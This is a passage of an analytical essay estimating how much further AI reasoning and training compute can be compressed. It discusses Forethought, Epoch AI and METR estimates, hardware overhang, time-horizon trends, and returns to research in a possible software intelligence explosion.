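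- 3.7-fold from a better balance between model size and data, known as Chinchilla scaling, which developers adopted after 2022
- 2.6-fold from everything else

The first two account for 88 percent of the gain on a logarithmic scale, and both grow with compute at large scales. A developer limited to 10¹⁶ operations would have gained perhaps 20-fold from a decade of new algorithms, less than from a decade of better chips.

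The extrapolation is long, since the largest models in the experiments had 29 million parameters and 2023 models used several orders of magnitude more compute. Making the difference between the two exponents a quarter smaller or larger gives totals ranging from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. Most of the gain came from two changes in all these variations, so that finding is more reliable than the total.

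In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), the AI researcher Steven Byrnes similarly estimates that, apart from the transformer and Chinchilla scaling, improvements to the core learning algorithm have raised efficiency less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30 percent a year. He separates these from better data, engineering that makes better use of particular chips, and methods that let models handle longer texts, whose value he can't quantify. He also sets apart new abilities, such as working with images, which can't be measured as gains in efficiency.

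Byrnes checks his account against nanochat, a small model that Andrej Karpathy trained for $73 in 2026 and that matches GPT-2, which cost about $43,000 to train in 2019. Byrnes suggests that this 600-fold saving might combine a sixfold gain from cheaper hardware, fivefold from learning algorithms, 2.5-fold from engineering and eightfold from data. The hardware and engineering gains make operations cheaper without reducing their number, so on this rough division the number of operations fell about 40-fold in seven years, or 1.7-fold a year. That is far below Ho's best guess, but GPT-2's performance is very low by current standards, and in Byrnes's account nanochat reached it without distillation.

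The argument that data is the largest source of gains starts with developers' spending. OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data, and Surge AI, which supplies human-made training data, had yearly revenue of over $1 billion. Developers have replaced much of their raw web text with filtered, rewritten and AI-generated material aimed at the tasks they care about. Ho thinks better data and growing scale are both important, but he isn't sure the numbers support either explanation. He thinks data probably better explains why models kept improving in 2025, when training compute grew little.

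Measurements of how much better data reduces training compute are less clear. Gundlach and colleagues cite a comparison of web datasets in which the newest cut training compute tenfold, but most of the older ones were within a factor of three of one another. Some studies that tried to exclude distilled models and AI-generated text still found very fast progress. Better filtering of web text alone can't explain a tenfold fall in compute each year. Training material written for particular tasks might, but no public experiment has isolated its effect.

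Reasoning training is one of the few recent changes whose effect has been estimated separately. In 2025 Epoch AI calculated that the first reasoning models gained as much on benchmarks such as GPQA and MATH as a conventional model would gain from about ten times as much training compute. Much of that gain comes from writing longer answers. According to Epoch AI figures cited by Du and colleagues, the length of reasoning models' output has been growing about fivefold a year. An estimate based only on training compute therefore counts the whole gain as efficiency and leaves out the extra compute used per question.

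Byrnes attributes most of the threefold yearly fall in answering compute to distillation. As the largest models improve, so do the small models trained on their outputs, which can then do work that used to need a larger model. If Byrnes is right, the fall in reasoning compute depends on developers continuing to build better large models.

### Past rates and limits

A measured gain shows how much room for compression there was at the start of the period, but not how much the newest systems have left. If reasoning compute fell threefold a year for three years, the compute used by the systems at the start could be cut by a factor of at least 27. Further gains may not be possible. For example, Kadane's method for the maximum subarray problem completed a trillionfold compression in five years, after which nobody could improve its growth rate.

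A steady trend doesn't show that the limit is far away, because a limited number of possible savings can be found at a constant rate until none are left. Byrnes points out that some kinds of savings have obvious limits, since a chip can't be more than fully used and a number can't take up less than one bit.

The choice of baseline can determine whether there is a trend. Gundlach and colleagues compared a series of ever-larger modern transformers with two older methods, the LSTM and a slightly simpler transformer. The series became 63 percent more efficient every year relative to the LSTM, but it was twice as efficient as the simpler transformer throughout, so that comparison showed no yearly gain. The algorithms stayed the same during the series and only the amount of compute changed. The compute behind notable models has been growing about fourfold a year, and if that growth stopped, this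 part of the measured progress would stop too.

Prices fall slowly at low scores. In the lowest-scoring group on GPQA Diamond, they fall 1.7-fold a year. Cheaper hardware accounts for a factor of 1.43, which leaves a factor of only about 1.2 for everything else. This may be because the compute needed for easy questions is approaching a lower limit, or because developers have lost interest in making weak models cheaper. Price data can't distinguish the two explanations.

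A past rate of decline is more useful when other evidence shows how much further compute can fall, because the two together give a rough date for reaching the limit. If compute fell threefold a year, a 100-fold reduction would take about four years and a 10,000-fold reduction a little over eight.

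## How much room for further compression is left?

How much further reasoning compute can be compressed depends mainly on the task. If a model now needs about 100 attempts to write a correct proof or program, better algorithms could plausibly cut its reasoning compute by 2 to 6 orders of magnitude, but they could save little more than one order of magnitude on a search with no structure to exploit. Forethought, a nonprofit research group, has published an estimate of about 12 orders of magnitude for training compute rather than reasoning compute, which falls to about 9.5 with recent figures for the largest training runs. All these estimates are based on a few measurements and many assumptions.

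### A floor for each factor

Solving a problem takes at least one attempt, so a model that now needs 100 attempts can reduce that number by at most a factor of 100, and a model that succeeds on its first attempt can't reduce it at all.

An attempt has to be long enough to contain the answer and any steps that depend on one another. The theorems of He and colleagues don't give a minimum length for a particular problem, so I assume in the estimate below that attempts at proofs and programs could become 3 to 100 times shorter. Under this assumption, a 20,000-token attempt could shrink to no less than 200 tokens, the length of a short program.

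The operations needed per token depend on the number of active parameters, and small models have improved quickly. *Condensing Law of Security Information* (2026) describes the "densing law", a trend that researchers at Tsinghua University fitted to 29 open models. They found that capability per parameter doubled about every 3.3 months, which would cut the parameters needed for a given performance 12-fold a year. *Small models, big threats* (2026) reports a similar fall, about tenfold in a year for one benchmark score, but warns that developers may have tuned their models to such tests.

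Over longer periods the reduction looks smaller. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) illustrates the densing law with a 7-billion-parameter model from 2026 that matches a 70-billion-parameter model from 2023 on general benchmarks. This is a tenfold reduction in about three years, but if density had doubled every three and a half months, the reduction would have been more than a thousandfold. The trend can't last long. If models kept shrinking tenfold a year, one with 100 billion parameters would be down to one million in five years, which is too few to hold much knowledge.

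Li argues that reasoning skill can be packed into fewer parameters but facts can't. If we know only that a university opened between 1500 and 2025, specifying the exact year takes about 9 bits, and no algorithm can work it out from other facts. Earlier experiments found that models store roughly 2 to 4 bits of facts per parameter. Li tested open models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters on 1,400 factual questions, from common to very obscure. Larger models scored higher, but newer models scored barely higher than older ones of the same size. The improvement over time was a tenth of what the densing law predicts and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

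Suppose a task draws on a billion bits of facts, or 125 megabytes. At two bits per parameter, a model needs 500 million parameters to store them. If it uses all of them for every token, it performs 10⁹ operations per token, 200 times fewer than the model with 100 billion active parameters in the earlier examples.

A sparse model can go lower, because it divides its parameters among sub-networks called experts and uses only a few for each token. Li found that total parameters predicted a sparse model's factual knowledge better than active parameters did, so storing facts adds more to the memory a model needs than to the operations it performs. But Gundlach and colleagues found that dense models, which use every parameter for every token, were still the cheapest at the lowest levels of accuracy. They suggest that an expert stops being useful below a certain size. Reasoning skill needs parameters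 too, and nobody knows how few are enough. The estimate assumes that active parameters could fall from 100 billion to between 30 billion and 1 billion, a saving of 0.5 to 2 orders of magnitude. Qwen3-30B-A3B, one of the Alibaba models described earlier, already uses only 3 billion.

Lower precision makes each operation faster but doesn't reduce the number of operations, so it doesn't count towards the compression factor. Vladimir Nesov writes in a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, that chips have usually run about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, and that Nvidia's Rubin chips run 4.4 times as fast.

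### Three kinds of task

The table applies these floors to search without usable structure, step-by-step simulation, and structured search. Savings are in orders of magnitude. The starting points and ranges are assumptions guided by the evidence above, not published estimates. Except in the first row, the starting model has 100 billion active parameters.

| Task | Starting point | Fewer attempts | Shorter attempts | Fewer operations per token | Total |
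|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search without usable structure | A program tests random candidates | 0–0.3 | No tokens | 0–1 (per candidate) | 0–1.3 |
| Simulation of 1,000 dependent steps | 1 attempt of 30,000 tokens | 0 | 1–2 | 0.5–2 | 1.5–4 |
| Proof or program, solved once in 100 attempts | 100 attempts of 20,000 tokens | 1–2 | 0.5–2 | 0.5–2 | 2–6 |
| Proof or program, solved once in a million attempts | 1 million attempts of 20,000 tokens | 3–6 | 0.5–2 | 0.5–2 | 4–10 |

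Trying the keys of a good cipher is a **search without usable structure**. A sensible AI system would write a program to do it, so each attempt would test one key and take perhaps 10,000 operations. Testing the keys in order instead of at random halves the expected number of attempts, and more efficient code might reduce the operations per attempt by up to a factor of ten.

The total depends heavily on the starting point. If a language model wrote out every candidate itself, at 20 tokens each, it would perform 4 × 10¹² operations per candidate, and switching to the program would save 8.6 orders of magnitude. The total also depends on the problem having no structure, which is usually believed but not proved. For HAWK, that belief was wrong by 19 orders of magnitude.

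On **step-by-step simulation**, the model already succeeds in one attempt, so all the savings come from shorter chains and smaller models, in roughly equal parts. A chain 100 times shorter would have to simulate about three steps per token, which small models have done only on very simple tasks.

The saving depends more on whether the model can write a short program to carry out the steps, as in the earlier example. If it can, the saving grows from 2.2 orders of magnitude for 1,000 steps to 8.2 for a billion, and stops growing only when running the program takes more computation than writing it. A large compression factor on this kind of task would therefore mostly show that the model had been working through steps that a program could carry out more efficiently.

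**Structured search.** With all three factors at their minimum, a model with 1 billion active parameters writes a correct 200-token answer at the first attempt. This takes 4 × 10¹¹ operations instead of 4 × 10¹⁷, or about four milliseconds instead of a little over an hour on the H100 chip from the first example. A more moderate improvement would be three attempts of 5,000 tokens each on a model with 10 billion active parameters, which would cut compute by a factor of about 1,300, or 3.1 orders of magnitude.

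On problems that a model solves once in 100 attempts, the three factors contribute about equally. On harder problems, reducing the number of attempts contributes most. If the model succeeds once in a million attempts, better guesses and checkers could save up to six orders of magnitude, while the other two factors together can still save only four. Saving all six would require training to make success nearly certain. If the solution depends on an unusual idea that even a much better model finds only once in 1,000 attempts, the maximum total saving falls from ten orders of magnitude to seven.

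### Savings that overlap

The savings in the three columns can't simply be added, because they often interfere with each other. A shorter chain may leave out the checking that made the answer reliable. A smaller model may need more attempts, or it may write so much that it uses more compute than a larger model, as the 9-billion-parameter model did in Du and colleagues' benchmark.

In training experiments by Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, the combined gain from the improvements they tested was about two-thirds of the sum of the separate gains, measured in orders of magnitude. If savings in reasoning compute overlapped to the same degree, the range for problems solved once in 100 attempts would be 1.3 to 4 orders of magnitude instead of 2 to 6. This is only a rough estimate, because the ratio comes from one set of experiments on training compute.

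### Forethought's estimate for training

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) takes the opposite approach. It compares the training of an AI model with human learning, then asks how much better than a human a learner could be:

1. A brain performs the equivalent of about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Thirty years is about 10⁹ seconds, so learning over that time takes about 10²⁴ operations.
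2. OpenAI would train GPT-6 with 10²⁹ operations, if GPT-6 surpassed GPT-4 by as much as GPT-4 had surpassed GPT-2.
3. If each of GPT-6's operations were as useful as one of the brain's, its training would be five orders of magnitude less efficient than human learning.
4. Better data and better learning algorithms could surpass human learning by another 4 to 10 orders of magnitude, for a total of 9 to 15. The midpoint is 12.

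Forethought treats improvements in chips separately and puts them at about six further orders of magnitude. Those would make operations cheaper, not fewer.

The range in step 4 comes from Tom Davidson and Houlden, in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*. They list seven ways in which a learner could improve on a human:

| Possible improvement | Their estimate of the gain |
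|---|---|
| More data for a system of the brain's size | 10 to 100,000-fold |
| More of the learning time spent on relevant material | 3 to 10-fold |
| Better-quality material | 3 to 300-fold |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints, such as slow signals | 3 to 100-fold |
| Combining the best of human variation | 3 to 10-fold |
| A fundamentally better learning algorithm | 3 to 30-fold |
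| Better coordination than language allows | 3 to 10-fold |

Together these gains multiply to between 4 and 14 orders of magnitude. Davidson and Houlden lowered the upper end to 10 because some of the gains might overlap. Most of the entries are guesses. The one for human variation, for instance, rests on a rough calculation that doubling the compute of human learning is equivalent to gaining about 30 IQ points, so 100 points correspond to a tenfold increase.

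The largest entry has a more serious problem, because it applies a rule for language models to the brain. The brain has about 10¹⁴ connections but, at one data point a second, receives only about 10⁹ data points in 30 years. The Chinchilla rule of 20 tokens per parameter would require two million times as many. Davidson and Houlden cite a calculation that a better-balanced model could match the brain with 4.5 orders of magnitude less training compute, or about 3 × 10¹⁹ operations. By the same rule, that is enough to train a language model with 500 million parameters. GPT-2 was three times that size and came nowhere near human ability, so the rule probably doesn't apply to brains. Davidson and Houlden accept that the brain may follow a completely different rule. Without this entry, the other six add up to between 3 and 9 orders of magnitude, before any allowance for overlap.

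Their range also describes how much more capable a system could become with the same training compute, whereas compression means reaching the same capability with less. They think the room for that could be much smaller, because nobody could train a human-level system with the compute GPT-4 uses to write one token. They note that the gains would far exceed any on record. The largest they found was a hundredfold reduction over three years in the compute needed to match GPT-2.

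### The estimate with 2026 training runs

Forethought's assumption of 10²⁹ operations has turned out to be too high for 2026. Until GPT-4, each generation of GPT models was about 100 times larger than the last. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ operations of pre-training to continue that pattern, but OpenAI broke it. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* projects that chip supply will allow training runs of 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ operations by 2030, so Forethought's figure is more plausible for the end of the decade.

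The best recent evidence comes from Anthropic, whose chief architect, Sam McCandlish, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10²⁶ operations each to train, and many took far less. They included models that had advanced the frontier, as the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Some may have taken more. Nesov guesses that Claude Fable 5.0 took about 3 × 10²⁶, and Ryan Greenblatt, quoted in *Over eight months of progress in two*, speculated that Claude Mythos took around 10²⁷.

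The next table repeats Forethought's calculation with these figures and leaves its other assumptions unchanged.

| Training compute | Gap to human learning | Total range | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ (ceiling for most 2026 Claude models) | 2 | 6–12 | 9 |
| 3 × 10²⁶ (Nesov's guess for Fable 5.0) | 2.5 | 6.5–12.5 | 9.5 |
| 10²⁷ (Greenblatt's guess for Mythos) | 3 | 7–13 | 10 |
| 10²⁹ (Forethought's assumption for GPT-6) | 5 | 9–15 | 12 |

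A reasonable revised estimate is therefore about 9.5 orders of magnitude, with a range of 6 to 13. The meaning of this reduction depends on how good the 2026 models are. If they are as capable as Forethought expected GPT-6 to be, developers reached that level with about 300 times less compute than Forethought assumed, and have already used up 2.5 orders of magnitude of the room for compression. If the models are less useful than a brain per operation, the gap is larger than the table shows. For example, if matching a human expert would take ten times as much training, one order of magnitude has to be added back to the estimate.

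### Is the brain a good yardstick?

The best argument for using the brain as a benchmark is that its efficiency is known to be achievable. If the estimate of the brain's speed is right, a person can become an expert mathematician after about 10²⁴ operations of learning. The brain also works under constraints that computers don't share, which suggests that it isn't the best possible learner. Its signals are slow, each connection adjusts using only nearby information, and unlike a transformer, it can't reuse one set of connection strengths in several places. Its basic design also has to fit in the genome, which holds at most about 10⁹ bits.

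On the other hand, nobody knows the brain's speed in operations per second with any precision, and a tenfold error there changes the whole estimate tenfold. Counting one lifetime also leaves out evolution, which shaped the brain's learning method and hardware together over hundreds of millions of years. AI developers have to find their own algorithms, and they run them on chips that were designed for other purposes and have limits such as slow memory access. Finally, a large language model stores far more facts than any person, and Li's results suggest that this part of its training won't compress much.

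At 10¹⁵ operations a second, the human brain would take less than seven minutes to perform the 4 × 10¹⁷ operations that a model uses for 100 attempts at a hard problem. A mathematician who works on the problem for eight hours uses about 70 times as many. So the brain provides no evidence that reasoning could be far more efficient, even if it shows that training could be.

### Why the two estimates don't add up

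The estimates of 6 orders of magnitude left for reasoning and 9.5 for training can't be added to get a total of 15.5 for AI. They measure different quantities, and a developer can often reduce one quantity by increasing the other. Some improvements would also be counted twice. For example, a learning method that produces better guesses reduces both the training needed for a given skill and the number of attempts needed at each problem.

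Davidson and Houlden describe one link between training compute and operations per token. If a better method lets a model be Z times smaller, each token takes Z times fewer operations, and training compute falls by a factor of Z² because the smaller model also needs Z times less data. If all 12 of Forethought's orders of magnitude came from smaller models, operations per token would fall by six orders of magnitude. A model with 100 billion parameters would shrink to 100,000, which at two bits each could store 25 kilobytes of facts, clearly too little for a general-purpose model.

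Applied in reverse, the same rule implies that if active parameters can fall at most a hundredfold, as the bottom-up estimate assumes, smaller models can save at most about four orders of magnitude of training compute at a fixed level of performance. Any further savings would have to come from learning more from each example or choosing better examples. This supports Davidson and Houlden's suspicion that there is much less room for doing the same work with less compute than for doing better work with the same compute.

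### From distance to years

If reasoning compute keeps falling about threefold a year, the 2 to 6 orders of magnitude of further compression for proofs and programs solved once in 100 attempts would take 4 to 13 years.

The published rates for training compute differ much more. The table uses Ho and colleagues' 2024 estimate of threefold, Epoch AI's best guess of tenfold, and MIRI's highest figure of 60-fold.

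| Distance in orders of magnitude | Years at 3-fold | Years at 10-fold | Years at 60-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 (bottom of the revised range) | 13 | 6 | 3 |
| 9.5 (revised midpoint) | 20 | 9.5 | 5 |
| 12 (Forethought's midpoint) | 25 | 12 | 7 |
| 13 (top of the revised range) | 27 | 13 | 7 |

The time depends more on the choice of rate than on the choice of distance. Raising the rate from 3-fold to 60-fold shortens the time by a factor of almost four, while the longest distance in the table is only about twice the shortest.

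A constant rate is also unlikely near a limit, because the easiest savings tend to come first. Davidson and Houlden assume that the return on research falls steadily as software improves and reaches zero at the limit. Under this assumption, if research effort keeps growing at its current pace, progress slows to half its initial rate by the halfway point, measured in orders of magnitude. If progress started at tenfold a year with 12 orders of magnitude to go, the first six would take about eight years, compared with six at a constant rate. Covering 90 percent of the distance would take 28 years instead of 11.

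## Would large remaining room produce sudden jumps in capability?

Large remaining room makes a sudden jump possible but doesn't cause one. Developers could cut reasoning compute by six orders of magnitude in threefold yearly steps over 13 years, or in a few months if someone finds the right method. Which is more likely depends on how new methods arrive and on whether AI systems can speed up the search for them. Measured capability has grown faster since 2024, but mostly without sudden jumps, and estimates disagree on whether AI research could accelerate itself.

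### What a saving buys

If a system can afford to examine C paths in a tree with b options per step, it can search to a depth of

d = log C / log b

Suppose b is 10 and a better algorithm examines each path with a hundredth of the compute. The system can then examine 100 times as many paths, which adds only two steps of depth. Reducing b from 10 to 3 at the same compute roughly doubles the depth, whatever the starting depth. The table gives depths in whole steps.

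| Search method | Depth with compute for 1 million original paths | Depth with compute for 1 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 10 options per step | 6 | 12 |
| 10 options, each path at a hundredth of the compute | 8 | 14 |
| 3 options per step | 12 | 25 |
| 3 options, each path at a hundredth of the compute | 16 | 29 |

Reducing compute by a constant factor adds more search depth when b, the average number of plausible options per step, is small. A hundredfold saving adds about four steps when b is 3 and 48 when b is 1.1, where most steps leave only one plausible option. A system that can try a million paths can search 19 steps deep if b is 2, 34 if b is 1.5 and 144 if b is 1.1. Steady improvement in a model's guesses can therefore increase its search depth faster and faster, without any single large discovery.

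Benchmarks can also make steady improvement look like a jump. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at each problem, and every problem needs 20 correct steps in a row. If the model gets 70 percent of steps right, it solves 8 percent of the problems. At 80 percent it solves 69 percent, and at 90 percent practically all. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has equal units the way a thermometer does, so whether a new model is a big leap depends on the scale. Here, the 10-point gain in step accuracy from 70 to 80 percent and the 61-point gain in the benchmark score describe the same improvement. But someone who needs the problems solved cares about the benchmark score, so the jump would still have real effects.

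### Hardware overhang

According to the overhang argument, a late discovery can have a large immediate effect because the hardware to exploit it already exists. In Hippke's experiments, for example, a modern chess program running on a 1990s desktop processor matched Kasparov, so the hardware existed long before the software.

If 100 attempts at a hard problem keep one H100 chip busy for a little over an hour, as in the earlier example, a large data centre today, with 100,000 chips, could work through about 90,000 such problems an hour. A thousandfold compression would raise that to 90 million as soon as engineers installed the new software. If the operators instead used the saving to search deeper, they would gain three steps at ten options per step (b = 10). An overhang therefore mainly lets a system do far more of what it can already do, unless the new method also reduces b.

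The history of AI only partly supports the argument. Two changes, the transformer and Chinchilla scaling, account for most of the measured gain in training efficiency, as we would expect from an overhang. But their benefit grew with training compute, so the gains came over several years as developers built more hardware.

A similar method discovered today would start with a much larger advantage. Extrapolating measurements by Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues to 10²⁶ operations gives the transformer an advantage over the LSTM of between several thousandfold and a few hundred thousandfold, depending on which version of their study we use. If nobody had found the transformer until now, all of that advantage would have arrived at once. However, these extrapolations go too far beyond the measurements to trust. The comparison also assumes that companies would have built today's data centres to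 train LSTMs, when they built them because transformers worked.

The closest thing to an overhang in recent years was the arrival of reasoning models in 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability and tested how well each curve predicted later models. On three of the measures, two straight lines described the data best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. The fourth measure, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. It gives a model five attempts to submit working code, without outside tools.

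The jump is hard to attribute to compression alone, because at about the same time developers also began using more compute per answer and more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. All three measures that accelerated focus mainly on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers.

### How smooth has progress been?

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures capability by time horizon, which is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and by November 2026 public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. That is one doubling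 every 4.2 months, so the latest models are not above the trend, although the change of tasks makes the comparison rough.

The trend has become steeper. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, cites earlier METR figures of 196 days per doubling for 2019 to 2025 and 131 days for 2023 to 2025. Even tenfold growth a year doesn't require sudden discoveries. In a model by Toby Ord that Tadepalli mentions, an AI has a constant chance of failing in each hour of human working time. Halving that chance doubles the time horizon, so a steady fall in the error rate is enough for such growth.

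*METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, attributed the faster growth since 2024 to reinforcement learning. After two years of doubling every 3.5 months instead of every seven, models' time horizons are about ten times as long as they would otherwise have been. The post described this gain as roughly two years of ordinary progress, achieved without faster growth in compute. It predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of compute spending. METR's November trend doesn't show a slowdown yet.

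Measurement error could hide a jump or create a false one. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of about five hours, and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had one of about 12. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the 95 percent interval for the later model ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the true change could have been almost nothing or more than tenfold. In January 2026 Cotra had predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, close to METR's November figure.

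The doubling time is more reliable than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks. Doubling times changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, while a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR's human testers were more skilled on the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

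Equal multiples of the horizon may not be equally hard to achieve. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than 2-minute tasks. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A small improvement could take a model across the first range and look like a jump in capability.

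A more serious objection is that the benchmark may not represent real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares extrapolated benchmark scores with internal data from OpenAI and Google on the length of tasks that models complete 80 percent of the time. For September 2026, the extrapolation gives 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's own estimate of about 12 minutes. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than forecasters had projected. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents complete 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, but fail 75 percent of complex coding tasks that involve inference.

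The gap in level arises partly because the tasks differ, since METR's have clear goals and checkable answers. The slower growth is harder to dismiss, although it covers only a few months. METR found a similar weakness when it asked models to design new AI evaluations. Its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

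### The software intelligence explosion

If AI systems could do AI research, better software would let the same chips run more or better AI researchers, who would then improve the software further. If this feedback kept accelerating progress without more chips or human staff, it would be a software intelligence explosion. Thorstad objects in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that arguments for such rapid self-improvement rest on growth assumptions with too little support. Economists have tried to test the central assumption by estimating one number.

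That number is the returns to research, r, which is how many times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Suppose AIs do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, so the amount of research they do each month is proportional to their efficiency. Each doubling of cumulative research takes twice as much new research as the last, but efficiency has risen by a factor of 2^r, so the doubling takes 2/2^r times as long. The doublings get shorter and progress accelerates if r is above 1, and they get longer if r is below 1. The table assumes that the first doubling takes a year and that the limit is still far away.

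| Returns to research (r) | Length of the tenth doubling | Time for all ten | Total gain in efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 42 months | 20 years | 256-fold |
| 1 | 12 months | 10 years | 1,024-fold |
| 1.2 | 3.4 months | 5.8 years | 4,096-fold |
| 2 | 17 hours | 2 years | about a millionfold |

A value slightly above 1 is therefore enough for an "explosion" in the technical sense, but not for a sudden one.

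Researchers estimate r by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort, both on a logarithmic scale. Tadepalli compares a new estimate with earlier ones by Ege Erdil and colleagues, Davidson and Houlden, Ho and Parker Whitfill, and Daniel Eth and Davidson.

| Estimate | Evidence | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
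| Tadepalli | Mainly the compute needed to run language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several fields | none given | 1–4 |

The estimate of r rises with the measured rate of efficiency growth. Tadepalli measures research effort by staff numbers at leading AI companies, which have grown about 2.4-fold a year, so r is above 1 if efficiency grows faster than that. Tadepalli's central value assumes that efficiency grows 2.5-fold a year. The price data for open models suggest 3.2-fold growth, which would give an r of 1.36. Epoch AI's best guess of tenfold would give 2.7, and MIRI's highest figure of 60-fold would give 4.8. But the last two rates are for training compute, and the number of AI researchers that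 a fixed stock of chips can run depends on reasoning compute. An estimate of about 1.1 to 1.4 is therefore easier to defend than one above 2.

Tadepalli adds a second condition, because research consists of many tasks and the ones AIs can't do will delay the rest. If research tasks vary in length the way the tasks in METR's collection do, every doubling of the time horizon automates about 60 percent of the work that still needs people. On this measure the returns are 3.45, which is above 1. Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with different combinations of plausible inputs, and both conditions held in 49 percent of them, though Tadepalli warns against reading this as a probability. The rate of efficiency progress accounted for 45 percent of the uncertainty about the outcome.

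### Compute and coordination bottlenecks

Tadepalli's model leaves out the compute that researchers need for experiments, which could be the main bottleneck. If half of research time is spent on experiments that nobody can speed up, even infinitely fast thinking would only double the pace. Testing ideas on small models only partly solves this. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations look good at small scale but not at large scale. Training for long reasoning would probably have done little for a model as small as GPT-2.

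One reply is that more efficient training makes each experiment smaller, and better researchers choose more informative experiments. This would help with most experiments, but testing a method that works only in the largest models still requires a large model.

The strongest direct evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities have recently improved about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (interval 1.3 to 3), and AI help with research probably explains most of the difference. METR also saw no bottleneck or sharply diminishing returns that would stop further acceleration. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the conclusion.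 A doubled rate is also compatible with r below 1, since AI assistance that stayed at its current level would speed up research once and then leave the growth rate constant.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) describes a system that can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But OpenAI expects overall research progress to lag behind the growth in its researchers' use of agents, because research has many other potential bottlenecks.

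Another problem is that the estimates of r include gains that came from growing compute rather than from research, because some innovations help more at larger scale. One of the figures behind Tadepalli's estimate covers only innovations whose benefit doesn't depend on scale. By that figure, they contribute about 9 percent a year, which would give an r of only 0.1.

Ho replies to this objection in the same Epoch AI article. Automated researchers might find methods that scale much better than current ones, or many small improvements that work at any scale. Better training data might also raise capability without more compute. Ho suspects that the first two would be hard to find, since human researchers would otherwise have found them already. He concludes that an explosion is less likely than he used to think, but still sees about a 15 percent chance of five orders of magnitude of software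 progress in one year.

Even with unlimited chips, researchers can't do everything at once. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of a robot factory that wants to double its productivity. No number of engineers could do it in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test one set of improvements before they can work on the next. Economic models usually assume that twice as many researchers always speed up progress by the same proportion. Trammell instead assumes that progress depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the technology for dividing and combining their work. He distinguishes three cases:

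- If that technology improves at least as fast as the supply of research effort, the usual conclusion about an explosion still holds.
- If it improves more slowly than research effort but faster than technology in general, an explosion still happens, but later.
- If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once, without continuing acceleration.

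AI research has both kinds of obstacle. Some steps in a training run have to wait for earlier ones, and extra chips allow more runs at once but don't shorten any single run. AI researchers that share weights also tend to have the same blind spots. Trammell remarks that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

However, copies of a model don't need years of education, and they can share code and experiment logs directly. Trammell expects this to produce a large but limited one-time increase in how many researchers can usefully work together.

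Efficiency could improve quickly even if rounds of experiments must run one after another. If each round takes three months and doubles efficiency, the yearly gain is 16-fold, which is faster than Epoch AI's best guess for training. With monthly rounds, it would be about 4,000-fold. Limits on parallelisation could therefore prevent endless acceleration but still allow efficiency to grow by several orders of magnitude in a year, if each round keeps producing the same gain.

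### How a limit on efficiency would end an explosion

The formula for r has no upper limit on efficiency, but real software does. As Forethought points out, every feedback loop of this kind must end in a plateau, and diminishing returns or regulation could slow it long before that. Suppose, as Davidson and Houlden do, that r falls steadily from its present value to zero at the limit. Acceleration then ends when r passes 1, which happens after

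accelerating stretch = headroom × (1 − 1/r)

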